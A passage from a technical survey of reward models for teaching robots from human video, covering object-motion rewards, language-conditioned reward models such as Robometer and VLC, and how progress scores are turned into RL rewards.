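1. Someone scans each object with a phone app and films the surroundings from several angles, which takes under a minute per object and under two minutes for the scene. Software turns the footage into three-dimensional models.
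2. A person does the task in front of a camera that also records depth. A tracking program estimates the object's position and rotation in each frame.
3. The researchers pick waypoints along this path. In simulation, an RL policy with access to exact positions learns to bring the object to each waypoint in turn.
4. The trained policy produces 500 successful simulated attempts, rendered with different lighting, object positions and camera positions. A second policy learns from them to choose actions from images alone, and this one runs on the real robot.

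The main part of the reward is

r = (1 − tanh(α·d)) + (1 − tanh(β·θ)) + 2i

Here d is the object's distance from the current waypoint, θ is the difference in rotation, i is the number of the waypoint, and α and β are scaling factors. The first two terms each lie between 0 and 1, so when the object reaches a waypoint and the next one becomes the target, they can drop by at most 2 in total. The last term rises by 2 at the same moment, so the robot never loses reward by moving on.

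Another term, 1 − tanh(k·h), rewards the robot for bringing its gripper close to the object, where h is the distance between them and k is a constant. This term depends on the robot's body, but no part of the reward depends on the demonstrator's hand, so the robot is free to grasp the object differently or push it.

The robot is less free to choose the order in which it moves objects. If a person sweeps three blocks at once, the waypoints require all three to move together. A gripper that carries the blocks one at a time would miss the intermediate waypoints, even though it could reach the last one. This problem did not arise in the five tasks that Dan and colleagues tested, because each involved moving one object.

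X-Sim ran ten trials per task on a real Franka arm and measured average task progress, which gives partial credit for approaching and grasping the object. Its method made about 30% more progress on average than the methods it was compared with. One of these replayed the person's hand path relative to the object. It did well at kitchen tasks, where a robot could move much as the person had, but poorly at tabletop tasks where the arm could not follow the hand. Ignoring the hand therefore helped most when the robot had to move differently from the person.

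Another comparison concerns perception more than reward. X-Sim achieved 83.3% of full progress on a task that required aligning one block letter with another. A method that also learned from object motion in simulation, but had to track the object while the real robot worked, achieved 43.3%. X-Sim needs object tracking only to process the human video. During deployment, small tracking errors can put a position-based policy in situations that were not in its training.

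For placing a mustard bottle, one minute of human video led to 90% success, compared with 70% for a policy that copied ten minutes of robot demonstrations. That minute excludes the time spent scanning the scene and objects. Even so, someone can record many more human demonstrations than robot demonstrations in the same time, and the simulator can produce many more from each human one.

Object-based rewards can also train a robot without simulation. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024) describes HuDOR, which tracks points on an object in one human video and rewards a real four-fingered robot hand for moving the same points in the same way. With about an hour of practice, the hand learned tasks such as opening a music box. Across four tasks, it performed four times as well as the baselines.

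### Predicting where the object should go next

A path taken from one video is tied to that demonstration. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) instead train a network on many head-camera videos of the same task, drawn from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. The network learns how points on the relevant object usually move from one frame to the next. They call the resulting score Motion Prediction Reward.

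They use existing models to find the object, outline it and track a grid of points through each video. The camera moves with the wearer's head, so they subtract the background's average motion from the object's. The network then receives the image, the positions of the points and the fraction of the video elapsed, and predicts where each point will be in the next frame.

After each robot attempt, the network makes the same prediction for every frame of the recording. If p is the predicted displacement of a point and q the observed one, the point contributes

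max(0, p·q / (‖p‖‖q‖))

Each point's score is the cosine of the angle between its predicted and actual movements, with negative values set to zero. A point that moves in the predicted direction scores 1, one that is off by 45 degrees scores about 0.71, and one that moves sideways or backwards scores 0. The length of the movement doesn't affect the score, so a slow robot can score as well as a fast person.

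Pauses in the human videos also harm a single-step score less than they harm VIP. If someone stops to answer the phone before opening a microwave, a value based on remaining time makes every earlier frame look farther from the goal. The pause affects a single-step score only in the frames where it occurs.

The step-by-step reward originally lay between 0 and 1, and finishing the task ended the attempt, so the robot kept moving the object around to collect more reward. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from the reward at every step, so that prolonging an attempt lowered the total. Agreement with predicted motion is not a change in potential, so the shaping theorem does not rule out this kind of behaviour.

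On a real Franka arm, they began with a policy that copied ten robot demonstrations. RL then learned corrections to that policy over 100 attempts, which took between an hour and an hour and a half. They repeated the training three times for each reward and task and tested each final policy 20 times. The figures are average success rates in percent:

| Policy | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
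|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting policy | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| After training with Motion Prediction Reward | 76.7 | 73.3 | 56.7 |
| After training with VIP's reward | 23.3 | 8.3 | 21.7 |

VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. Unlike in VIP's original real-robot experiments, the policy could learn to produce images that the encoder scored too highly. In one run of the cloth task, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there. The goal image showed the gripper in that position, above the folded cloth.

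In one failed attempt to open the microwave, the gripper missed the handle but still pulled back as if opening the door. VIP gave the attempt some reward because the arm's movement looked right, but Motion Prediction Reward gave it none because the microwave had not moved.

In simulation, Verghese and Atkeson's Motion Prediction Reward did as well as VIP at opening a cabinet and better at opening a microwave. It also outperformed RoboReward, a general reward model that rates whole attempts, on the microwave task. However, its success rate for the microwave varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points over three runs. Verghese and Atkeson also trained a separate network for each task, which took 12 to 48 hours, while VIP is a general model that needs only a new goal image for each task.

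The score counts only the movement of points on the object, but the robot's body can still affect it because the network that predicts this movement receives an image that includes the robot arm. The network was trained on images of hands and has to make sensible predictions for images of a gripper. It also receives the fraction of elapsed time, so a robot that spends much longer than a person on one part of a task may get a prediction for the wrong stage. The hardware results suggest that these errors were tolerable for three household tasks, but they do not show how large the errors were.

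### Translating the person into a robot

The opposite approach is to keep the body in the image but replace the person with a robot. In *AVID*, Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019) did this with CycleGAN, an image-translation method that doesn't need matching pairs of images. They then used the translated images as examples of what the robot should achieve.

CycleGAN trains one network, G, to turn human images into robot images and another, F, to turn robot images into human ones. Two more networks learn to distinguish translated images from real ones, which pushes G and F to produce realistic images. The training loss also includes the differences between x and F(G(x)) and between y and G(F(y)), where x is a human image and y a robot image, because an image translated there and back should be unchanged. The cycle resembles the one in temporal cycle-consistency, but runs between two kinds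 of image instead of two moments in time.

Smith and colleagues kept only the frames from each translated demonstration that showed the end of a stage, such as the cup in the coffee machine. They trained a classifier for each stage to recognise these frames and used the logarithm of its estimated probability as the reward. When the classifier detected success, a person confirmed or rejected the result with a key press. Rejected images became new negative examples, which made the classifier less likely to repeat the mistake.

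A real Sawyer arm made coffee in 8 of 10 attempts and took a cup out of a drawer in 7 of 10. The coffee task required 30 human demonstrations, random footage of the person and the robot, and 131 key presses. The coffee result slightly overstates what the arm learned, because the arm only had to stop within five centimetres above the button before a programmed movement pressed it. Policies that tried to follow the full translated videos completed neither task.

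Translated images can show things that a list of boxes leaves out, such as a gripper holding the cup, but some of the translations contained a displaced gripper or a deformed cup, so the first classifiers learned from faulty examples. The method also assumes a one-to-one correspondence between human and robot images, which Smith and colleagues approximated by using similar viewpoints and bodies of roughly similar shape. That assumption fails in the sweeping task, where no natural image of a small gripper matches a long stick touching three blocks at once.

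AVID also requires images of the new robot in the scene before it can define a reward, and Smith and colleagues trained a separate translator for each task. An object-based score requires no information about the robot's appearance, but it does require identifying which objects matter.

### What a score for objects leaves out

If a robot knocks over a glass that is not on the list of scored objects, its reward does not change. Changes that the chosen description cannot express also leave the reward unchanged. A bounding box, or a position and rotation, can locate a cup but not show how full it is, so neither would be enough for the pouring task that Sermanet and colleagues taught their robot from images.

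Only some object descriptions work for soft objects. X-Sim represents each object as a rigid model, which excludes cloth and, without further work, drawers and doors. Tracked points can follow a cloth as it folds, so Verghese and Atkeson could include one. The hand or another part of the object can cover these points, so their system selects a new grid of points once more than 30% of the object's points are hidden.

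Contact is harder to recover. An object can follow the right path while the robot holds it in a precarious grip, and a policy that learned that grip in simulation may drop the object in reality. X-Sim uses default values for mass and friction, so the problem may not appear in simulation. None of these scores measures how hard the robot squeezes.

In *HandMimicX*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot hand with 20 joints grips objects. They argue that existing policies that focus on the object often bend the fingers unnaturally or make implausible contact. Their reward is for moving an object to a series of target poses, but it also includes information from the moment the person first touched the object: which parts of the hand made contact, how the fingers were bent, and where the hand was relative to the object.

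In simulation, the average success rate over eight tasks was 85.4% with this information and 75.1% without it. Success at hanging an umbrella rose from 64.1% to 83.9%, but success at placing an eggplant in a basket hardly changed, and stacking bowls became slightly less reliable. On the real robot, the full method succeeded in 57 of 80 trials. It does not model contact forces, and errors in reconstructing the hand or object can carry over into the policy.

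The improvement came from putting part of the demonstrator's body back into the reward. This is reasonable for a robot hand with fingers that correspond to human ones, but a two-fingered gripper has no equivalent of a ring finger or palm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge having done little testing on other bodies.

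## Language-conditioned reward models trained on many bodies

Object-based rewards are designed to keep the demonstrator's body out of the score. Language-conditioned reward models leave the body in the image and rely on varied training videos. If those videos show many different arms closing drawers, the model may learn to ignore the differences between arms.

Language-conditioned reward models also require less from the user, who supplies an instruction such as "put the bowl on the table" instead of new videos or a goal image. The model takes the instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and outputs a score for progress or success. The same network serves every task. Most of the recent models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a large network trained on images or video together with text.

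Papers on these models tend to merge three claims: that the training data contained many bodies, that the model correctly scores attempts by a body missing from that data, and that a policy trained on the score succeeds on such a body. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model trained on twenty robots may still score a twenty-first incorrectly, and a policy trained to maximize a score may fail at the task even if that score ranks recorded attempts well.

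### Matching a video to a sentence

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, *Video-Language Critic* (VLC), on videos of many robots and used it to train policies for a simulated robot. VLC takes an instruction and 12 frames spread across the attempt. CLIP's image and text encoders process these separately, and a transformer combines the results in order and outputs a score for each time step. CLIP itself compares an image with a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, but Alakuijala and colleagues found that doing the same with video lost too much information about whether the task was complete.

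The training labels are captions. In a batch of videos v with captions c, the first loss asks the scorer S to find the right caption for each video:

−log( exp S(vᵢ, cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(vᵢ, cⱼ) )

If a video scores 2 with its own caption and 0 with the only other one, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A second term of the same form asks for the right video for each caption. Another loss penalises any drop in the score during a successful video:

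max(0, Sₜ − Sₜ₊₁)

where Sₜ is the score for the video up to step t. Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 contain one drop, so the penalty is 0.1 before weighting.

A scorer can do well on both losses without following the task. If only one video in the batch contains a drawer, the drawer identifies the caption. A score that stays constant throughout a video does well on the other loss because it never drops. Alakuijala and colleagues noticed that matching objects to captions solved part of the problem, so they chose between versions of the model using 19 sets of simulated attempts. In each set, the robot started from the same scene and reached for different objects, and only one attempt followed the instruction. They also trained on failed attempts, when they had them, as videos that match no caption.

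The VLC paper tests transfer between bodies by training its reward model on 698,000 captioned episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robot laboratories. It then uses the model to train policies for the simulated Sawyer arm in Meta-World. The training videos do include real Sawyer arms, but only in about 2,300 episodes (0.33%).

The policies received exact state information. Their reward was a weighted sum of the VLC score and a sparse reward for success. The table gives success rates in percent on 25 tasks, measured at the point in training where Meta-World's hand-written reward solves the task:

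| Tasks | Sparse reward only | With VLC trained on Open X-Embodiment | With VLC trained on Meta-World |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 easier tasks | 53 | 54 | 65 |
| 13 harder tasks | 62 | 72 | 91 |
| All 25 | 58 | 63 | 78 |

The score learned from other robots added 5 percentage points overall, with an uncertainty of about 4 points on each figure. The gain is clearer on the harder tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues also report that learning was 2.1 times as sample-efficient with VLC, but this average excludes every task left unsolved with one of the two rewards.

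Videos from Meta-World added 20 points. They showed the same robot, scenes and tasks as the test, so the new body alone does not explain the gap between 63% and 78%. New tasks were less of a problem when the body and setting were familiar. After training on 40 Meta-World tasks, VLC raised success on six others from 41% to 72%.

### Asking a general model about progress

GVL involves no reward training. It gives a general VLM the instruction and frames from the attempt, and prompts it to estimate how far the task has advanced in each frame. If the frames arrived in order, the VLM could give steadily rising numbers whatever the frames showed, so GVL shuffles them and then puts the estimates back in chronological order. For example, if the VLM receives frames 3, 1, 4 and 2 and estimates 60%, 0%, 20% and 30%, the reordered values are 0%, 30%, 60% and 20%, which suggests that something went wrong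 at the end.

Shuffling hides the frame number, but an arm that has returned to its resting position can still show that a frame comes from the end of a video. Shuffling also hides the direction of movement, which might otherwise help the model interpret an ambiguous frame.

GVL can also take an example video with the question, and the example can show a person. In principle, a human demonstration could then show the VLM how to judge a new robot without any training. The results below do not test this use. They come from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which ran GVL as a zero-shot estimator, with GPT-5 mini as the VLM, for comparison with its own reward model.

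The first measure is the correlation between score and time in successful videos, which should be high if the score rises steadily. The second is Kendall's tau on final scores, which measures how well they rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. In scenes outside Robometer's training data, GVL had a correlation of 0.21 and a tau of 0.19.

TOPReward also leaves the VLM unchanged. It prompts the VLM to judge whether the video completes the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. With Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, Liang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 and a tau of 0.13. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

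Neither result is strong evidence about how the models handle unseen bodies, because the VLMs' training data is not public and may well include ordinary web images of the test robots.

### Running successful videos backwards

Most robot recordings show successful attempts, but a robot that learns by trial and error often fails. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a language-conditioned reward on a small set of demonstrations, uses it to pre-train a policy, and then improves that policy on new variations of the tasks. It reports results twice as good as the baselines in simulation and a fivefold improvement for policies on a real two-armed robot, though these gains are on new tasks rather than new bodies.

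ReWiND gets its examples of lost progress by rewinding successful videos. Liang and colleagues do the same, choosing three moments in a successful video, t₁ < t₂ < t₃. They play the video from t₁ to t₃, then backwards to t₂, and the progress labels fall during the backward part. If the moments are frames 2, 5 and 8 of a ten-frame video, the labels rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.5. In another version, the whole section plays backwards.

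Rewound videos are easy to produce and help a good deal. When Liang and colleagues left them out of Robometer's training, tau in new scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts fell from 0.32 to 0.15.

However, a reversed success looks little like a real mistake. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that it can be physically implausible and may miss how robots actually fail and recover. If a robot places a bottle in a basket, the reversed video shows it lifting the bottle out. A robot that drops the bottle produces very different images, and one that closes its gripper on empty air may produce images that appear in no successful video.

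The ReSTEP dataset contains 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with 418 real errors marked. REMORA, the reward model introduced with it, trains on progress labels that fall during an error and rise again during recovery. Suppose progress is growing by 0.01 per frame and has reached 0.4 when an error of 20 frames begins. The label falls at the same rate, to 0.2. If the current stage ends 30 frames after the error with a target progress of 0.5, the label then rises by 0.01 per frame to reach it. The rate of decline is a convention, since nobody measured how much progress each mistake had undone.

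REMORA tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that uses reversed video. But every ReSTEP episode uses the same type of robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether real mistakes made by one body would help a model recognise another's.

### Grading an attempt or comparing two moments

RoboReward trains a VLM to grade an attempt at a task from 1 to 5. It fine-tunes the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena, a collection of robot policy evaluations that are mostly failures. To get more failures, RoboReward uses other VLMs to write new instructions for videos of successful attempts. For example, a video of a robot picking up a banana might get an instruction to pick up an apple and a low grade. This teaches the model to check the object, but the video still shows a competent movement.

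RoboReward grades whole attempts, but reinforcement learning often benefits from a reward at every step. Liang and colleagues obtained per-step rewards by applying the model to single frames or to the video up to each moment, although it was not trained for either use. Its five-grade scale is also too coarse to show small improvements. Both limitations put RoboReward at a disadvantage in comparisons with a model designed to score every frame.

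VLAC estimates the change in progress between two frames, rather than the level of progress in each, as a number from −1 to 1. A negative number directly marks a setback. However, Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that errors may accumulate when one adds up these changes. VLAC was trained on about 300,000 human and robot trajectories, and the same network can predict actions.

Robo-Dopamine also learns changes between states, but it is designed to use a goal image and several camera views, and to adapt to each task with one demonstration. Liang and colleagues tested it without the goal image, and it still reached a tau of 0.45, close to RoboReward's 0.47 and 0.50. VLAC scored below 0.1.

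### Robometer: progress labels and comparisons

Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. For each frame of a video, it outputs the progress made and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

Liang and colleagues use eight frames from every video, which keeps the model from treating length as a sign of quality. They insert a learned marker after each frame of the first video and read the progress estimate from the network's internal state at that marker. Each estimate depends only on the frames up to that point, so the model can score an attempt that is still under way. Another marker, placed after the second video, uses both videos to produce the comparison.

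In a successful video with T frames, the progress label for frame t is t/T. Recordings often continue after the robot has finished, so Liang and colleagues checked ten videos from each source and set a point, usually 80% to 95% of the way through, after which progress counts as complete.

This labelling makes no sense for a failed attempt, where progress may rise and fall several times. Most failed attempts therefore enter the training only through comparisons, which take three forms:

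- **Different outcomes.** A success should beat a failure at the same task.
- **Different tasks.** A video of the instructed task should beat a video of another task. If the model has to give progress for the wrong video, the label is 0 throughout.
- **Rewound video.** A forward video should beat its rewound version.

The total loss is the sum of the losses for progress, success and comparison. With progress labels alone, the average tau in new scenes was 0.29. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised it to 0.51, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means about 82% of pairs are in the right order.

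In one example, a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's progress estimate rose during the approach and fell sharply after the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high.

The wording of the instruction can change the score. For a long coffee-making task, the estimates stopped rising or sometimes fell when the instruction was short, but rose steadily when it described the steps in detail. A user who wants a reliable reward for a long task may therefore have to write out the procedure or split it into stages.

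Robometer predicts a probability for each of ten levels of progress and outputs the average level, weighted by those probabilities. If a frame is equally likely to come from a stage at 20% or 80%, the average is 50%, which matches neither. REMORA instead selects whichever likely level is closest to its previous estimate, and it keeps a running memory of earlier frames. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model working from a few sampled frames may miss past events that matter in a long task.

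### Scores for robots outside the training data

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 entries from 21 kinds of robot and from human video. This count overstates the variety because 34,098 long recordings of one AgiBot robot become 216,911 entries when each step of a task is also counted separately.

For the test, Liang and colleagues recorded new attempts at three universities. Three of the robots were absent from RBM-1M: the SO-101, a small single arm, and two-armed robots from Trossen and Koch. The table gives Kendall's tau for three models. Comparing the first two shows the effect of Robometer's design, since they use the same data, while the last two share a design and differ in data:

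| Test robot | In RBM-1M | RoboReward-4B | Robometer trained on RoboReward's data | Robometer trained on RBM-1M |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Franka, first laboratory | Yes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Franka, second laboratory | Yes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| xArm | Yes | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| SO-101 | No | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Trossen | No | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Koch | No | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Robometer ranks attempts by unseen robots about as well as those by familiar ones. The average tau in the last column is 0.65 for robots in RBM-1M and 0.64 for the others. This is good evidence that its scores can carry over to a new body, although the comparison isn't controlled because the tasks differ between robots.

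The table gives less support to the idea that training on more bodies is the reason. RoboReward's data has about 45,000 episodes from 13 kinds of robot. Training on RBM-1M instead raised tau for all the single-armed robots, with the largest gain for the xArm, which RBM-1M includes, but tau fell for the two unseen two-armed robots. The samples are small, with only 27 Trossen attempts, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign of a general benefit for unseen bodies. RBM-1M also added many failed attempts, which could explain part of the improvement for the single-armed robots.

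The pretrained VLM matters more clearly. When Liang and colleagues trained ReWiND's much smaller network on RBM-1M, using fixed image and text features, its tau was 0.01, so the same million entries were of little use for ranking attempts without a suitable network. Much of Robometer's ability to score new bodies probably comes from what Qwen3-VL had learned before it received any reward labels.

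Robometer was much better at recognising the wrong task than a poor attempt at the right one. When it compared pairs of videos from the test robots, it was correct 97.6% of the time if the videos showed different tasks and 82.5% if they showed attempts of different quality. For the Trossen robot, the figures were 99.0% and 76.2%. A robot's body can thus be familiar enough for the model to identify the action but not always to judge how well the robot performed it.

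### Policies trained with these scores

The strongest policy results come from a robot that the reward model had already seen. Liang and colleagues began with π₀, a pretrained policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at each of two tasks with a Franka arm. They left π₀ unchanged and used online RL to learn which random inputs to give it. On unseen robots, they used Robometer only with existing recordings:

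| Use of the score | Robot | In RBM-1M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online RL, moving a bowl | Franka | Yes | 20% to 85%; RoboReward reached 55% |
| Online RL, two-stage cooking task | Franka | Yes | 20% to 70%; RoboReward stayed at 20% |
| Offline RL, two tasks | SO-101 | No | 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative |
| Choosing clips for imitation, two tasks | Trossen | No | 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative |

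With the Franka, the reward model also served as the success detector. RoboReward reported 51 successes, but 45 were false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them correct. The test shows that a general reward model with no further training on the task can improve a policy, but both π₀ and Robometer had trained on data from this type of robot.

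For the SO-101, the researchers collected successful and failed attempts and trained policies on the mixture. One task, putting bread in an oven, had 30 successes and 45 failures. A sparse reward and RoboReward gave similar results, and Robometer did better than either. This is evidence that Robometer can provide a useful reward for an unseen body. But, as in VIP's experiments with weighted imitation, the policy learned only from recordings, which already included successes by that robot.

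The Trossen experiment is further from RL. Robometer's score was used to pick 100 good clips for each task from a larger collection of unlabelled recordings. A pretrained policy then learned to imitate these clips rather than to maximise the score.

VLC, combined with a sparse reward, guided online learning on a simulated arm that was rare in its training data. A full test would use online RL on a robot entirely absent from the reward model's training data, with no separate signal for success. Neither VLC nor Robometer provides this test.

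More recent work has also used critics to select training data. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026), two people supervise twelve robots while a model called VLAC-CUT divides the robots' attempts into useful progress, idle time, failures and recoveries. In the next round, the policy is trained only on the useful parts and the human operators' corrections. The policies reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four real-world tasks.

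Zhai and colleagues also trained on the human corrections alone. With the same amount of human correction, adding the selected robot clips made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. This comparison measures the value of reusing the robots' own attempts, but it doesn't test transfer to a new body.

### What the human videos contribute

Robometer's training dataset, RBM-1M, includes 37,030 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS and 35,902 entries from collections that pair human and robot demonstrations. Even if every entry in the paired collections showed a person, human video would make up less than 7% of the dataset. Liang and colleagues included the paired collections to help the network represent a task the same way across different bodies.

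The EPIC-KITCHENS clips have noisy descriptions and end times, so they provide no progress labels and are used in training only for comparisons. They can help the model distinguish one task from another, or a forward video from a rewound one. They help less directly with recognising a poor attempt, because the comparisons between success and failure come from robot data.

A direct test of whether human videos help Robometer score an unseen robot would train it twice on the same robot data, with and without those videos. Liang and colleagues did not run this test, though they did test the effects of comparisons, failed attempts and network design. They remark that training only on EPIC-KITCHENS helped to predict rewards for robot videos, whereas training only on EgoDex, another collection of human video, did not. They suggest that the varied and cluttered backgrounds in EPIC-KITCHENS may be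 the reason, but give no figures. Their remark suggests that human video can teach a model something useful about robots, but leaves open whether it adds anything to a million robot recordings.

VLC doesn't answer this either, because it leaves human video to future work. Among the earlier methods, DVD comes closest. Adding human clips raised its success on new simulated tasks, but it had only a few hundred robot clips to start with. Human video may matter less when robot data is plentiful, or it may still supply scenes and tasks that robot labs rarely film.

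Verghese and Atkeson, who learned an object-motion reward from human video alone, suggest combining it with a general reward model such as RoboReward. The object-motion reward would guide each step, and the general model would check at the end whether the attempt succeeded.

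## From a progress score to a trained policy

What a robot learns depends on both the progress score and how that score is converted into reward. Different conversions of the same score can train a robot to finish a task, to stop just short of finishing, or to fail as early as possible.

### One score, three ways of paying it

Suppose an attempt can last 100 steps and progress rises by 0.05 per step while the robot works. Policy A reaches 0.9 at step 18, then holds still until time runs out. Policy B finishes at step 20, which ends the episode. A third policy crashes the robot at step 1, with progress at 0.05, and this also ends the episode. Without discounting, they earn:

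| Reward at each step | A: stops at 0.9 | B: finishes | Crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The score | 82.35 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| The score minus 1 | −17.65 | −9.5 | −0.95 |
| The change in the score | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A receives a total reward of 8.55 while its score rises and 0.9 in each of the remaining 82 steps, while B misses 80 steps of reward by finishing. Subtracting 1 from the score makes the reward negative at every step before the task is finished. Finishing early then ranks above waiting, but crashing ranks above both because it avoids 99 steps of negative reward. Only rewarding the change in score ranks B first and the crash last, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so waiting adds no reward and crashing avoids no penalty.

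The first two rows go wrong because the episodes differ in length. Adding a constant to the score changes a policy's total by that constant times the number of steps. If every attempt ran for 100 steps and the score kept its last value, using the score as the reward would give totals of 82.35 for A, 90.5 for B and 5 for the crash. Subtracting 1 from the score at each step would lower all three totals by 100 without changing their order. Using the score as the reward is therefore safe in this example as long as neither success nor failure ends an episode early. On a real robot, running every episode to full length uses up practice time, and a robot that has crashed may have to stop anyway.

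XIRL uses negative distance to the goal as its reward, which penalizes every step, as in the second row, while VIP rewards the change in that value from one step to the next. The first row also shows why Verghese and Atkeson had to subtract 1 from their motion reward.

### Discounting brings back the pay for waiting

The simple sum of changes no longer holds once the algorithm discounts later rewards by γ. Let Φₜ be the score after t steps. The algorithm adds Φₜ with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when the robot arrives at that score, and subtracts it with weight γᵗ one step later. The two no longer cancel, and a fraction 1 − γ of the earlier weight remains:

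Σ γᵗ(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φₜ

The sum on the left starts at t = 0, and the sum on the right starts at t = 1. No policy can change −Φ₀. The remaining term is the discounted total of all later scores, which is a scaled-down version of the quantity in the first row of the table.

Discounting does little harm in the example, where B earns 0.91 and A earns 0.83 with γ = 0.99. But discounting causes problems when a robot has to lower its score before it can finish. Suppose a robot holds a part badly at a score of 0.9. It must put the part down, which lowers the score to 0.7, and pick it up again, which raises the score to 1 after k more steps. Regrasping the part therefore earns −0.2 + 0.3γᵏ. Without discounting, this is a gain of 0.1 however long it takes. With γ = 0.99, it is a loss once k exceeds 40, and the robot does better by holding still, which earns 0.

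Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive the same result and instead use the discounted change γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ as the reward, which is the form the shaping theorem requires. A robot that waits at 0.9 now receives a penalty of 0.009 per step. If it waits forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.9, which cancels the value of reaching 0.9.

The discounted change cannot train a policy on its own, because with a bounded score and an endless episode every policy has the same return, −Φ₀. Real episodes end after some number of steps T, which adds γᵀΦ_T to the return. In the example this term is 0.82 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.05 for the crash, which ranks them correctly. But this ranking comes from how the episode was cut off. The theorem's guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, and the three policies then tie again.

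### Adding a signal for success

The usual remedy is to add a separate bonus for finishing. The required size depends on how the designer turns the score into a reward. If the robot receives the score itself at every step, B overtakes A only when the bonus exceeds 71.85. If it receives the change in score, B is already ahead without a bonus. In the regrasping example, a bonus of 1 makes the second grasp worthwhile even if it takes 60 steps.

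Tan and colleagues give the robot a reward of 1 whenever estimated progress reaches 0.95, so no person has to watch it. The full method succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on three real-world tasks. Without the discounted form of shaping, the success rate fell to 41.3%, and the robot learned to reach nearly finished states and stay there.

In simulation, shaping mainly helped the policies learn faster. Over ten tasks, Tan and colleagues report 81.0% success with the shaped reward and 79.9% with only a sparse one, but policies trained with the shaped reward got most of the way to their final success rate in 395 practice attempts instead of 560. On eight real tasks, the gap in success was much wider, 95.2% against 68.0%, but that comparison also changed the RL algorithm, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward.

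The success signal comes from thresholding the same progress score, so the guarantee preserves the best policy for the model's estimate of success, which may differ from actual success. If the model gives a score of 0.96 when a peg is lying beside its hole, the shaping and the success signal are both wrong, and the best policy under the combined reward may leave the peg there. Adapting the model to each new task with one demonstration reduced such errors. Without this adaptation, success on the three tasks was 63.2%, and the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

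*TimeRewarder* takes its success signal from the environment and adjusts its weight so that neither part of the reward swamps the other. The other part is a predicted change, which a network reads off two neighbouring frames:

r = F(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) + α · success

Here F is a fraction of the task between −1 and 1. Because it is not computed as the difference between two stored scores, the changes around a loop need not add up to zero. If the network gives 0.03 for a small push forward and −0.02 for the push back, each round trip earns 0.01. Training on pairs of frames in both orders discourages such errors but does not rule them out.

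### Planning and recorded data ask less of a score

Some uses of a score don't require deciding how to turn it into a reward. For example, adding a constant to the score doesn't change how a planner ranks action sequences of equal length. But such a planner is limited by its short horizon. If it looked 12 steps ahead, as VIP's did, it would reject the second grasp in the example above if the recovery took 20 steps, because the score would only fall from 0.9 to 0.7 within its horizon.

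In reward-weighted imitation, each recorded action gets a weight of exp(ωr), where r is its reward. Adding a constant to r multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Those relative sizes depend strongly on the scale of ωr. With ω = 0.1, an action with reward 1 counts only 11% more than one with reward 0, and with ω = 5 it counts 148 times as much.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. Choosing the best of several finished attempts takes only a correct ordering, so success at it doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are meaningful. Planning needs a score that is smooth, locally informative and fast enough to compute for many candidates. Learning from fixed recordings depends heavily on how the score treats behaviour unlike the good demonstrations. In online RL, a large vision-language model may be too slow to call at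 every control step, so they suggest using a small model for frequent updates and a large one for important transitions.

### Where the demonstrations stop

Online RL also needs a more accurate score. A new policy acts almost at random, so the robot soon reaches states that no demonstration showed, where the score is a guess. Even if the guesses are too high as often as too low, the errors do not average out, because RL steers the policy toward states whose scores are too high. Zakka and colleagues kept XIRL's encoder frozen, so it could not correct such errors.

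Two methods correct the score while the robot practises. In the first, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, train a network on pairs of frames from the same video to give the later frame a higher number u(s). They fix the number for the starting frame at 0 and estimate the probability that a state is further along than the start:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

The first part of the reward is the logarithm of p, which flattens quickly as u rises. If u is 0, 3 and 6 at the start, middle and end of a task, this part of the reward is −0.69, −0.05 and −0.002, so nearly all of the gain comes in the first half.

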